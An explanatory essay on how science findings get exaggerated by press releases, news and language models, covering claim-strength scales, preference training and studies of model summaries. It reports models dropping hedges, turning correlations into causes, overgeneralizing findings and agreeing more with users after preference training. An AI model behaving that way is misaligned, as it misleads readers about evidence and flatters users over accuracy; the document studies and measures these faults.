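# Accuracy costs when language models are trained to make information engaging

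## Popularization, claim strength and training on preferences

Popularization is the rewriting of specialist findings for non-specialists. Journalists and press officers have long done this, and people now use large language models for much of it. Developers train these models partly on what people prefer to read. If people prefer bold claims to careful ones, this training could teach a model to make bold claims even when they are less accurate.

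### One finding in two versions

Take an invented finding:

> Among 412 Danish adults aged 60 to 75, daily coffee drinking was associated with slightly higher memory scores, and may protect memory.

A writer who wants the finding to be engaging, so that readers choose it, read on or respond, might turn it into this:

> Coffee keeps your memory sharp.

The short version changes the finding in five ways. The word "keeps" turns an association into a cause, although the imaginary researchers assigned nobody to drink coffee and the drinkers may already have differed from everyone else in health, income or schooling. The short version also drops "may", the only sign of doubt. It replaces the 412 older Danes with "you", which includes readers of any age and country. It changes the past tense, which tied the result to one set of measurements, to the present tense, which presents it as generally true.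 Finally, it omits "slightly", so a reader cannot tell whether the effect is one extra word on a memory test or ten.

In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) sort such changes by whether they affect causality, certainty, generality or sensationalism (wording that stirs curiosity or emotion). A report can strengthen a claim in one of these respects and weaken it in another. In their example, a paper described a correlation between weight conversations involving fathers and dieting among adolescents. The popular version was about parents and kids in general, and it said the conversations "could" cause eating disorders. The claim became more causal and more general but less certain, which a single score for exaggeration would not show.

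Writers can exaggerate without intending to mislead. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* attributes most exaggeration to a wish to be impactful, clear and accessible.

### Claim strength, hedges and generics

Claim strength is a claim's place on a scale from no relation to definite cause. *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) divides this scale into four steps. Most of the cue words below come from *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2020). The example sentences about coffee are invented.

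| Step | Typical wording | Coffee and memory |
|---|---|---|
| No relation | "not associated with", "does not cause" | Coffee drinking was not associated with memory scores. |
| Correlation | "associated with", "predictor" | Coffee drinking was associated with higher memory scores. |
| Possible cause | "may", "might" or "appears to", with a causal verb | Coffee may protect memory. |
| Definite cause | "increases", "leads to", "reduces" | Coffee protects memory. |

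Wright and Augenstein count a press release as exaggerated if its main claim ranks higher on a scale of claim strength than the claim in the paper's abstract, and as downplaying the paper if it ranks lower. A phrase like "coffee and memory" can't be ranked because it doesn't state a relationship between the two.

The steps are partly a matter of convention. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, used seven levels. *Characterizing the spread of exaggerated news content over social media* (2018) illustrates them with claims about wine and cancer, placing "wine can cause cancer" on its own level between "might cause" and "causes". Yu and colleagues instead group "can" with the definite causes. The 2018 paper also grades a whole document by its strongest statement. By that rule, the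 Danish finding already counts as a possible cause because of its last three words, and the coffee headline is one step higher. If only the measured result were graded, the difference would be two steps.

Readers may not notice all differences in claim strength either. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, merged "may cause" with "is associated with" because earlier experiments had found that general readers often cannot tell them apart. A model that replaces one phrase with the other changes the written claim, but perhaps not what readers understand. Changing either phrase to a definite causal claim is a greater concern.

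A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain, such as "may" or "suggests". Hedges often appear with causal verbs, as in "may protect", but a writer can also hedge a correlation or a number. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a case where losing a hedge could alter treatment. A radiology report offered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, as one possible explanation for empty space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, dropped the hedge when it paraphrased the sentence and presented the disease as the explanation. Expressing more certainty than the source is called certainty inflation, and expressing less is called certainty deflation.

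A generic is a statement about a whole category that doesn't specify a quantity. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives the example "Children like sweets", which could mean some, most or all children. "Coffee keeps your memory sharp" is similarly vague because it doesn't specify the dose or the drinkers. Peters and Chin-Yee also look for results broadened by changing the past tense to the present or by turning a description into advice ("Older adults should drink coffee"). A summary overgeneralizes when its conclusion is broader than the one in the source text.

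Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that science needs generics where the evidence supports them, and that generics make difficult material easier to understand. But someone who asks for a summary of a particular study is asking what that study concluded.

### Faithfulness, truth and calibration

A summary is faithful if it preserves what its source claims, including the scope of the claim and the doubt attached to it. It is true if what it says matches the world, so a faithful summary of a mistaken paper is false. If a large randomized trial showed next year that coffee preserves memory in adults of every age, "Coffee keeps your memory sharp" would be true, but it would still be an unfaithful summary of the Danish study.

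Peters and Chin-Yee assessed whether summaries were faithful to the original papers, not whether the papers' conclusions were justified. This keeps the measurement manageable, because the scientific questions can be hard to settle. Wang and Yu describe a dispute over observational studies, in which investigators do not assign treatments. Some scholars would reserve causal language for randomized trials, while others hold that rigorous methods can justify it without one. The drawback of the faithfulness standard is that a summary that repeats an abstract's exaggerated claims is still scored as fully faithful.

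Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its own answers matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The "may" in the coffee finding reflects the researchers' doubt, so a model could be very well calibrated on quiz questions and still delete it. Belem and colleagues therefore treat expressed certainty as separate from both factuality and calibration, and call preserving it "epistemic faithfulness". For developers, good scores on a factual quiz are weak evidence that a model will keep the hedges in a medical abstract.

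### How a model learns from preferences

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about governors, executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

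The next stage is fine-tuning on examples. Developers show the model instructions paired with good answers and train it to imitate them.

The next stage is preference optimization, which trains the model to produce answers that people, or a model of people, prefer. The training data usually consists of pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In the classic method, developers first train a reward model on many such comparisons until it gives higher scores to the chosen answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the language model writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and the procedure changes the language model's parameters to make the wording of high-scoring answers more likely. If raters tended to choose the bold coffee sentence over the careful one, the reward model could learn to score boldness highly, and the language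 model could then become bolder about statins and sleep as well. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, heavy optimization favors answers that it mistakenly scores too highly. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model, which is the model as it was before preference optimization.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, it compares how far the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers have moved from their values under the reference model, and widens the gap in favour of the chosen one. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall, but the rejected answer's falls further.

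A simpler method is rejection sampling, or fine-tuning on winning answers. The model writes several answers to each request, often 10 to 30, and a reward model or an audience picks the best. Developers then train the model to imitate the winning answers. They discard the rest, so the training doesn't directly show the model what to avoid.

In all these methods, "chosen" means better than the alternative. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer need not be correct, and that sometimes every answer in the comparison is wrong. If a rater sees two coffee summaries that both omit the "may", their choice can only teach the model which unhedged version reads better.

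Preference data may also be made without anyone comparing the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs from the training of the open model OLMo 3, in which a large model wrote every chosen answer and a very small one wrote every rejected answer. The same paper measured how often the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 agreed with a user's stated view. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the outcome, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the expected one (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Agreeing with users is a different fault from dropping hedges, but the result is a reason not to assume that later training on checkable problems will remove a habit learned from preference data.

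### Four meanings of "engaging"

Researchers have trained models towards at least four targets that go by the name of engagement or sit close to it.

The most common form of preference data is a rater's choice between two answers. The rater may be a paid worker with pages of instructions, or a visitor to Arena, a public site that shows two anonymous answers side by side. Raters often grade how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the grade to a win or loss before training. That label doesn't record what made the winner better, such as its accuracy, layout or opening line.

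Audience votes are an engagement signal in the stricter sense of recorded behaviour that someone uses to measure success. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model on data from Reddit, a discussion site where users vote comments up or down. They counted a comment as a success if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment above it, which corrects for community size. People vote for jokes, tone and relevance, and no one asks them whether the comment was accurate.

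Satisfaction is a user's rating of a single answer, often a thumbs up or down. Warmth is a property of the answer, and developers may train for it because they expect users to like it. Lambert gives the example of a person panicking about tomorrow's presentation. A blunt reply tells them to practise and stop overthinking, while a warm one first acknowledges that the situation is stressful. Both contain usable advice, so warmth need not reduce accuracy in a case like this, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does in others.

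Persuasion is judged by what the audience does afterwards. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for simulated audiences of twenty personas, all played by GPT-4o-mini. Each persona chose between two messages, and El and Zou fine-tuned the models on the messages the majority chose. Asking which pitch would make someone buy is different from asking a paid rater which answer is better, even though the resulting data look the same. Models trained on the replies will learn different things, so a result about one training target is weak evidence about another.

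### Three claims to keep apart

The conclusion that chatbots exaggerate research because they were trained on preferences rests on three claims that are easy to conflate, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The first claim is that models distort findings. Researchers test this by comparing a model's text with the source and counting lost hedges, raised claim strength and overgeneralizations. The second is that reward signals disfavour caution. Researchers can test this with a minimal pair, two texts that differ in only one feature, such as the presence of "may", by checking which text the raters, voters or reward model score higher. The third is that preference training causes the distortion. Testing this requires comparing the same model's output on the same sources before and after training, with nothing else changed.

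Any of the three can be true without the others. A base model is trained on a great deal of journalism and could have picked up the headline style there, before any preference training. A reward model might give a lower score for every "may" and still change the trained model little, if the penalty for drifting from the reference model is strong. Or the reward might favour short answers without penalizing doubt itself, and hedges would be cut along with other words. That last problem would need a different fix from a reward that penalizes caution.

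In an early experiment, *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) gave three models 100 abstracts about spurious correlations, such as one between UFO sightings in Utah and American patents. They asked for a "catchy and engaging" headline that also upheld journalistic honesty. GPT-4o-Mini presented the correlation as a cause in 35% of cases and Gemini-1.5-Pro in 34%; Claude-3.5-Sonnet did so less often. These results show that models, at least these now-old ones, sometimes overstate evidence when asked for engaging headlines. The experiment cannot show that the word "engaging" caused the errors, because it included no plain headlines for comparison. It also did not test the effect of preference training, since it used only finished models.

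## How human writers distort findings, and whether it wins them readers

People often overstate research in newspapers, press releases and even scientific papers, so a model trained on their writing may exaggerate even before preference training. Whether preference training makes this worse depends partly on what readers like. If they enjoy careful writing as much as bold writing, a model can please them without becoming less accurate. Much of the evidence on both points comes from studies of British health news by one group of researchers at Cardiff University.

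### Exaggeration in press releases and news

Sumner and colleagues (2014) checked whether journalists are to blame for overstated medical stories, as people tend to assume, by comparing each news story with the paper behind it and the university's press release about that paper. They gathered 462 press releases on published health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, and 668 national news stories about the same research.

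A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. The coders rated advice on four levels, from no advice to explicit advice to the public. "Children who are thirsty should be encouraged to drink water" is explicit advice to the public, but a recommendation that hospitals adopt a screening test is not, because it is explicit but isn't addressed to the public.

For correlational studies only, the coders graded causal claims on their seven-level scale. They graded the abstract and discussion of each paper. For each release and story, they graded the title and first two sentences, because news writers put the main claim first. For research on animals, cells or simulations, they checked whether a writer had described the result as if it were about people, for example by writing about "a pregnant woman's stress". Coding one release with its paper and its stories took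 three to four hours. A second coder repeated about a quarter of the work, and the two agreed 91% of the time.

| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that contained it | Stories that contained it when the release did | Stories that contained it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

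Each row covers a different part of the sample: 213 releases for advice, 182 for correlational studies and 105 for research on animals, cells or simulations.

*How much are readers misled by headlines* (Fradera, 2017), an article for the British Psychological Society, overstated how common exaggeration is in news coverage of correlational studies. It reported that 81% of news articles on these studies contained exaggerations, but that rate applies only to articles whose press release was already exaggerated. The rate among all the articles was 39%.

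News stories were far more likely to overstate a cause when the press release had done so, but this does not prove that the release was responsible, because the comparison was observational. If a paper on coffee and memory ends with a page on how caffeine might protect brain cells, for example, a press officer and a journalist could independently present the correlation as causal.

That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because journalists do copy from releases. In European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2022), Ionica Smeets, who worked on a Dutch study of press releases, says that more than 99% of British science articles and 84% of Dutch ones contain a quotation, usually the one in the release. Only 7% of articles add a quotation from an independent expert, and articles without one tend to be exaggerated more often. Releases therefore very likely influence news to some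 extent, but the size of that influence is uncertain, because the gap between 81% and 18% includes any effect of the papers themselves.

University press officers usually draft press releases with the scientists and do not send them out without the scientists' approval. Sumner and colleagues therefore place most of the responsibility on the scientists.

### Later samples and a possible improvement

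In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) applied the same coding to 534 press releases from scientific journals such as *The Lancet*, *Nature* and *Science*. These releases exaggerated less often than the university releases had: 23% exaggerated advice and 21% exaggerated causal claims. Scientists usually have less say over a journal's release than over their own university's, although many believe that they are the ones who restrain press officers. The researchers suspect that journals exaggerate less because they compete less for attention.

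News stories again resembled the press releases. When a journal's release overstated a causal claim, 80% of the stories did too, compared with 26% when the release did not.

The two samples together contained 996 press releases and 1,250 news stories, enough to study caveats, or statements of a study's limits. Only 14% of releases on correlational findings included a caveat about cause. When the release had one, 46% of the resulting stories did too, compared with 10% when it did not. Journalists evidently keep some of the caveats they are given.

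*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the original study on 348 releases that the same 20 universities issued in 2014 and 2015. The result for causal claims was almost the same, as 82% of stories contained exaggerated causal claims when the release did, compared with 16% when it did not.

The result for advice did not hold up. Exaggerated advice was, if anything, slightly less common in news stories whose press release had exaggerated advice (49%) than in the others (60%). Bratton and colleagues attribute this to how exaggerated advice was defined. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible press officer may add a warning not to eat too much. The warning counts as exaggerated advice because it isn't in the paper. Anyone who scores a language model for turning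 findings into advice faces the same problem, since a sensible warning can get the same score as a reckless recommendation.

The share of press releases that exaggerated animal findings into claims about humans had fallen from 36% to 21%. In the meantime, most of the universities had signed an agreement to be open about their animal research, including in press releases. Researchers and press officers had told the Cardiff group that one reason for not mentioning the mice was to avoid drawing attention to the laboratories that kept them. So at least some of the exaggeration was not an attempt to please readers.

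Causal overstatement may also have declined. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* compares the first half of 2014 with the first half of 2015, just after the original study was published and widely noticed. The rate in press releases fell from 28% to 13%. The researchers removed every mention of the year from the texts to keep the coders from favouring one year.

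The comparison rests on only 98 releases, so the margins of error are wide, at 16% to 45% for 2014 and 6% to 25% for 2015. The rate in 2011, by a similar definition, was 19%, so 2014 may have been a bad year, after which the rate returned to normal. Scrutiny from other critics of health news or staff changes at press offices could also have contributed to the drop.

Overstatement in the news stories fell from 30% to 20%, which was not statistically significant. But we should expect only a small drop. If about 70% of stories repeat an overstatement when the release contains one, and 15% introduce one when it doesn't, then cutting the rate in releases from 28% to 13% would lower the rate in news only from about 30% to 22%.

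### Overstatement in the papers themselves

All these rates leave out exaggeration that was already in the paper. Wang and Yu used a program to look for causal claims in the conclusions of 81,132 abstracts of observational studies, and found at least one in 31.0% of them. They had already excluded some 23,000 other conclusions that made no causal claim, so the share among all conclusions would be closer to a quarter.

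The program classified wording and did not assess whether a study was good enough to support a causal claim, so this figure is not an error rate. Some patterns suggest that researchers do fit their wording to their evidence. For example, causal claims were least common in cross-sectional studies, which measure everyone only once, making it hard to tell whether the coffee drinking or the good memory came first.

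Other patterns have less to do with evidence. Causal claims were more common in papers by small teams and less experienced authors, even after Wang and Yu adjusted for topic, study design and journal. They were also more common among authors from countries that score high on an index of discomfort with uncertainty.

Research on smaller samples shows a similar pattern. In the before-and-after comparison of 2014 and 2015, about 40% of 168 papers with correlational evidence already contained causal claims, and the researchers had to drop those papers before measuring what the press officers had added. The share may be higher in the news. *Quality of information in news media reports*, a systematic review, estimates that 51% of news reports make causal claims from non-randomized studies, with a margin of error from 40% to 62%.

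### Whether exaggeration wins coverage

A press officer who exaggerates presumably hopes for more coverage. The Cardiff studies measured coverage as uptake, the share of press releases that led to at least one news story. Uptake shows what journalists and editors chose to cover, but not how many people read the stories. The uptake results for causal claims in the three British samples were as follows.

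| Releases | Uptake without causal exaggeration | Uptake with causal exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | 50% | 57% |
| Journals, 2011 | 49% | 66% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | 56% | 57% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and each time the researchers concluded that they had no evidence that exaggeration attracts coverage. That is accurate, but it doesn't show that exaggeration has no effect. All three differences favour the exaggerated releases, and the margin of error in the first sample runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 22, so a worthwhile benefit could have gone undetected. The results for advice were mixed. Journal releases with exaggerated advice got less coverage than the others, 34% against 53%.

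An independent Dutch study by Schat, Bossema and colleagues did find a benefit. Among 129 releases from Dutch universities in 2015, exaggerated ones were 1.45 times as likely as the others to get into the news. The confidence interval, 1.02 to 2.04, only just excludes no effect. Bratton and colleagues could not tell whether the country, the year or something else explains why the Dutch result differs. All four samples are compatible with a modest gain in coverage.

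The evidence on caveats is a little more encouraging for careful writers. In the combined British sample, 63% of releases with a caveat about cause led to news, compared with 47% of those without one. Releases with a caveat about advice led to news slightly less often (48% against 56%), but there were only 29 of them and the difference was well within the margin of error. In the Dutch study, releases with caveats got slightly less coverage.

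None of these comparisons can separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the research it describes. Press officers may add caveats mainly when a study is exciting enough to get coverage anyway, which would make caveats look harmless. They may also exaggerate mainly when a study is dull, in which case exaggeration could win coverage for many of these studies and still show no advantage overall.

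### The randomized trial of press releases

A randomized trial can remove this problem, because chance decides which press releases receive the cautious wording. Adams, Challenger and colleagues ran one with nine British press offices at universities, journals and research funders (*Claims of causality in health news*, 2019). The offices sent in their drafts shortly before publication, and the researchers randomly divided 312 of the drafts into four groups.

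For one group, the researchers suggested headlines and main claims that matched the evidence, with "may" or "associated with" for observational studies and "increases" or "can increase" for experiments. For a second group, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could establish a cause. A third group received both suggestions, and a control group received an irrelevant change, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink". Press officers could refuse any of these changes.

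The researchers then coded 2,257 news stories and analysed them in two ways. The intention-to-treat analysis compares releases by the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever the press office published, and so keeps the advantage of randomization. The as-treated analysis compares releases by their final wording. Because press officers chose that wording, this comparison is as open to hidden differences between releases as the earlier observational studies were.

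| Outcome | By assigned group: suggestion / no suggestion | By final wording: present / absent |
|---|---|---|
| News headline matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| Main claim in the story matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| Story stated whether the study could show a cause | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |
| Uptake, for matched claims | 55% / 55% | 58–60% in both |
| Uptake, for the sentence about cause | 53% / 56% | 66% / 52% |

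By assigned group, only the difference in headlines was statistically significant, and it came mainly from the releases that had received both suggestions.

The randomized comparison was weak because the groups ended up with similar releases. Many drafts were already cautious before the researchers suggested changes, and press officers rejected many of the suggestions. Among observational studies, 91% of final releases made a suitably cautious main claim in the groups that had received that suggestion, compared with 82% in the groups that had not. A nine-point difference would barely change the coverage figures even if caution mattered a good deal, so the identical uptake of 55% is not very informative.

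The groups differed more in their use of the sentence about cause, which appeared in 40% of releases for which the researchers had suggested it and in 17% of the rest. Releases for which they had suggested it were three percentage points less likely to get coverage, a difference that could easily be chance. But the suggestion had changed only about one release in four, so if the difference was real, adding the sentence would have lowered a release's chance of coverage by about 13 points. When releases are compared by their final wording instead, those with the sentence were 14 points more likely to get coverage.

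So the trial leaves open whether caution reduces the attention a finding gets. It is better evidence that caution is practical. Before the trial, fewer than 10% of releases on observational studies contained an explicit caveat about cause. More than 30% of the drafts that press officers wrote for the trial contained one, before the researchers had suggested anything. When a release included such a caveat, a fifth of news stories carried a similar one, but stories almost never added one when the release had none.

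### What readers take from "may", "linked" and "causes"

Wang and Yu relied on experiments by Rachel Adams and colleagues at Cardiff when they merged "may cause" with "is associated with". Fradera describes how the Cardiff researchers showed 71 people a series of headlines and asked them to rate, on a scale up to 100, how far each one meant that one thing caused the other. "Being breastfed makes children behave better" scored 75 or more. Versions with "is linked to" or "is associated with" instead of "makes" scored around 50.

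In further experiments, people rated "can make" below "makes" but above all the other wordings. They treated "may", "might" and "could" as interchangeable, and rated them no higher than a plain statement of association, and sometimes lower. People with more scientific education gave similar ratings.

Under the seven-level scale, 33% of the university releases from 2011 overstated a causal claim. The rate falls to 19% under a definition closer to how readers understand the wording, which counts only "can cause" and definite causal wording as overstatement. Much of the 33% came from changes that few readers would have noticed, such as "associated with" becoming "might increase".

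The score of 50 for "is associated with" is also concerning, since a purely correlational statement arguably deserves a lower one. In *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, Gershman and Ullman (2023) tested how people interpret such statements, using invented words so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants read, for example, that Themaglin was associated with a higher risk of Pneuben, and had to choose which of the two caused the other. Across several wordings that mentioned a higher or lower risk or probability, they chose the thing named first as the cause in 82% to 94% of answers.

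The forced choice alone could have produced these answers, so in a further study with 100 people, Gershman and Ullman added the option that some other factor caused both things. Most people still chose the causal reading when the sentence mentioned a change in risk. When it said only that one thing "is associated with" another, most rejected a causal reading, but 47% did not. Real headlines may mislead less, because readers who know something about coffee can think of other explanations, which participants could not do for Themaglin.

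A writer can also create a causal belief without using a causal verb. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* reports in its title that explaining an observational result is enough. Popularizers often explain results, because a mechanism makes a finding easier to follow and more interesting. Suppose a model writes that coffee drinking "was associated with" better memory and adds a sentence on how caffeine protects brain cells. The main claim is worded correctly, so a comparison of claim strength would find no error, but many readers would conclude that coffee improves memory.

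### Whether stated doubt costs interest or trust

Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, tested whether caveats make science news less interesting to readers. In their first experiment, 164 people read nine short stories adapted from press releases, including one reporting that extra testosterone reduces empathy. The stories ended with no caveat, with a general remark that more research was needed, or with that remark and a specific reason for it. Half the participants rated how confident the researchers seemed, and the other half rated how interesting the story was.

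The general caveat lowered perceived confidence by about 14 points out of 100, and the specific one by about 19. Interest changed by less than half a point. The experiment could have been too crude to detect a difference in interest, so Bott and colleagues compared the two explanations and found that the interest ratings were more than eight times as likely if caveats had no effect as if they had one. Another group of readers found the stories just as easy to understand with or without the caveats.

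In the next experiment, even an irrelevant caveat lowered perceived confidence by 6 points. The researchers had added an unrelated sentence about brain activity and introduced it as a limitation of the study. When they introduced the same sentence as an exciting development, neither confidence nor interest changed noticeably.

To check that the interest scale could detect a difference, they then used two stories they expected young readers to enjoy and two they expected to bore them. The choice of story changed interest by 10 points, while the caveats changed it by 0.2 points.

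Editors might be less tolerant than readers, so the last experiment took place in a mock newsroom. Twenty-nine postgraduate journalism students had 40 minutes to decide which press releases deserved a story. Half the versions of each experimental release said bluntly that the study could not show cause and effect. The researchers also varied the headlines, so some students read that testosterone "reduces" empathy and others that it "may reduce" it. Neither change had a detectable effect on the students' choices.

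The students explained their decisions mostly by how appealing or new the story was and how many people it would interest. For releases with caveats, only 17 of the 323 reasons they gave concerned the caveat. But the study had only 29 students, and they were not working editors. The evidence that "may" is harmless in a headline is also weaker than the evidence that caveats are harmless at the end of a story.

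Readers also seem to keep trusting scientists when an article expresses uncertainty. SciComm Bites' *Hitting the brakes on the hype train* describes an experiment by Ratcliffe and Wicke, who varied whether a news article presented a discovery as certain or uncertain, and whether a scientist involved in the study or an outside scientist commented on it. The level of certainty made little difference to trust in the scientists. If anything, readers found the scientists and their data more credible when the article presented the discovery as uncertain. The news report itself gained credibility only when the scientists who had done the study disclosed its limits.

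This matters for a language model because it summarizes research it did not do. Readers may respond better to "The researchers caution that they cannot show a cause" than to the same doubt expressed as the model's own, though this experiment did not test text written by a model.

### Where accuracy and appeal do conflict

In the body of an article, accuracy and reader interest seem to conflict little. Readers rate a story with a caveat as just as interesting as one without, and journalists in training pick it just as often. Topic matters far more. Human writers still leave caveats out most of the time, so their habits are poor evidence of what readers want. A press officer may omit a caveat for fear of losing coverage, or just to keep sentences short.

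How much uncertainty journalists convey also varies with the outlet. Fiscutean and Rosu counted words that signal scientific uncertainty in coverage of COVID-19 and found more of them in specialist science publications than in general ones. Both kinds of outlet used more of these words early in the pandemic, but by its declared end only the general outlets had returned to their earlier level. Journalists can also be too cautious. Poynter reports on a large computer analysis in which they often understated findings, for instance by replacing exact numbers with "roughly".

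According to a 2026 paper on clickbait, *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, only 40% of news readers go beyond the headline, and people click more on short, simple headlines. "Coffee keeps your memory sharp" is shorter and simpler than any accurate version of the Danish finding. Readers who prefer it may not object to doubt, but a writer paid by the click would still learn to cut the "may", the "slightly" and the age of the participants. The readers in Bott and colleagues' study could not show such a preference, because they had agreed to read each story to the end before rating it.

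Each reader also scored only one version of a story, either with or without its caveat. Raters who supply preference data usually compare two answers to the same request. When both answers cover the topic equally well, a difference in wording that changes an interest rating by a fraction of a point could determine which one a rater prefers. Over thousands of such comparisons, a reward model could learn a preference that no individual rater would notice having.

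## Measuring overgeneralization in model summaries

Language models can broaden a finding even when they aren't asked to make it catchy. Peters and Chin-Yee asked ten models for ordinary summaries of scientific texts, and the summaries from six of the models contained broad conclusions significantly more often than the original texts did. A developer could use the same method to compare a model before and after preference training, though the result would depend on what the method counts as an error.

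### The coding procedure

The sources were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. Half of the abstracts came from four leading medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and half from *Nature*, *Science* and two other journals. The articles were all clinical studies from the same medical journals. Each model summarized the same texts, some of them several times and in response to differently worded requests, which produced 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of articles.

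Two coders then read the sources and the summaries, looking only at claims about results. They checked for three features:

- a generic, which in this scheme is always in the present tense, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense
- advice, such as a statement that doctors should recommend a treatment

They called a text "generalized" if it had at least one of these features and "restricted" if it had none. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from. Agreement was high, at 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

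Peters and Chin-Yee report two counts. The overall count is the number of generalized summaries minus the number of generalized sources. The specific count is the number of generalized summaries whose source is restricted.

The overall count lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were generalized, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries, so its overall count is 45. Its specific count is 48 because it broadened 48 restricted abstracts, and the overall count is lower because it also narrowed 3 generalized ones. Claude 2 broadened 10 of the full set of 200 abstracts and narrowed 13, so the overall count makes it look almost perfectly faithful, although 23 of its summaries differed in scope from their sources.

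### The coffee finding under this coding

Suppose the invented Danish study had reported only that daily coffee drinking was associated with slightly higher memory scores among 412 adults aged 60 to 75. The coding would treat five possible summaries as follows.

| Summary | Coded as | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Among 412 older Danes, coffee drinkers had slightly higher memory scores. | Restricted | Past tense, particular people |
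| Among 412 older Danes, coffee improved memory. | Restricted | Past tense, particular people |
| Among older Danes, coffee drinking is associated with slightly higher memory scores. | Generalized | Present tense |
| Coffee keeps your memory sharp. | Generalized | Generic, present tense |
| Older adults should drink coffee. | Generalized | Advice |

The second summary presents a correlation as a cause and still passes, so anyone using this method also needs to measure certainty and causal strength. The third summary is close to the source but gets the same score as the headline.

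The original finding also included the statement that coffee "may protect memory". This is a present-tense claim about coffee in general, and Peters and Chin-Yee count such claims as generalizations even when hedged. A strict coder would therefore classify the source as generalized. "Coffee keeps your memory sharp" could then not count as an overgeneralization, because the source would already be in the broader category.

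The same problem affects half of the real abstracts. Of the 100 abstracts from non-medical journals, 88 were already generalized, compared with 20 of the 100 medical abstracts. Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue in *Generalization bias in science* that researchers broaden their findings automatically and often unintentionally, which would help explain the 88. Each of the four older models produced between 83 and 91 generalized summaries of the non-medical abstracts, close to the original number. The models may have copied the broad claims faithfully or made them broader still, but the coding does not distinguish between the two.

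The newer models summarized only the medical abstracts. The main results therefore come from a field whose top journals often report results in the past tense, which creates many chances for a summary to be scored as broader than the original.

### Results by model

These results are for the 100 medical abstracts when models were asked only to summarize. The rates also differed when models were asked to be accurate or when the randomness of their output changed.

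| Text | Generalized, out of 100 | Abstracts broadened | Abstracts narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 22 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 26 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 29 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 48 | 3 |
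| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 71 | 2 |

For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee give the last two counts only for all 200 abstracts together.

LLaMA 3.3 did worst by a wide margin. It broadened 71 of the 80 abstracts that were still restricted, the only ones it could broaden.

Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rates, and in the paper's statistical analysis none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote twice as many generalized summaries as there were generalized abstracts, broadening 22 and narrowing 2. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

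Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. LLaMA went from 51 to 89, and Claude went from 19 to 31 and then 40. But ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo, and DeepSeek did slightly better than two of the older models.

They offer preference training as one explanation, since raters may favour confident, widely applicable answers and models may learn to supply them. As support, they point out that ChatGPT-4.5, which was still a research preview, overgeneralized less than most of the other new models. This is weak evidence because it concerns only one model, which also differed from the others in many other ways. They also suggest that models may have learned to overgeneralize from their training text. Because they did not compare any model before and after preference training, their results show that models broaden findings but not which stage of training is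 responsible.

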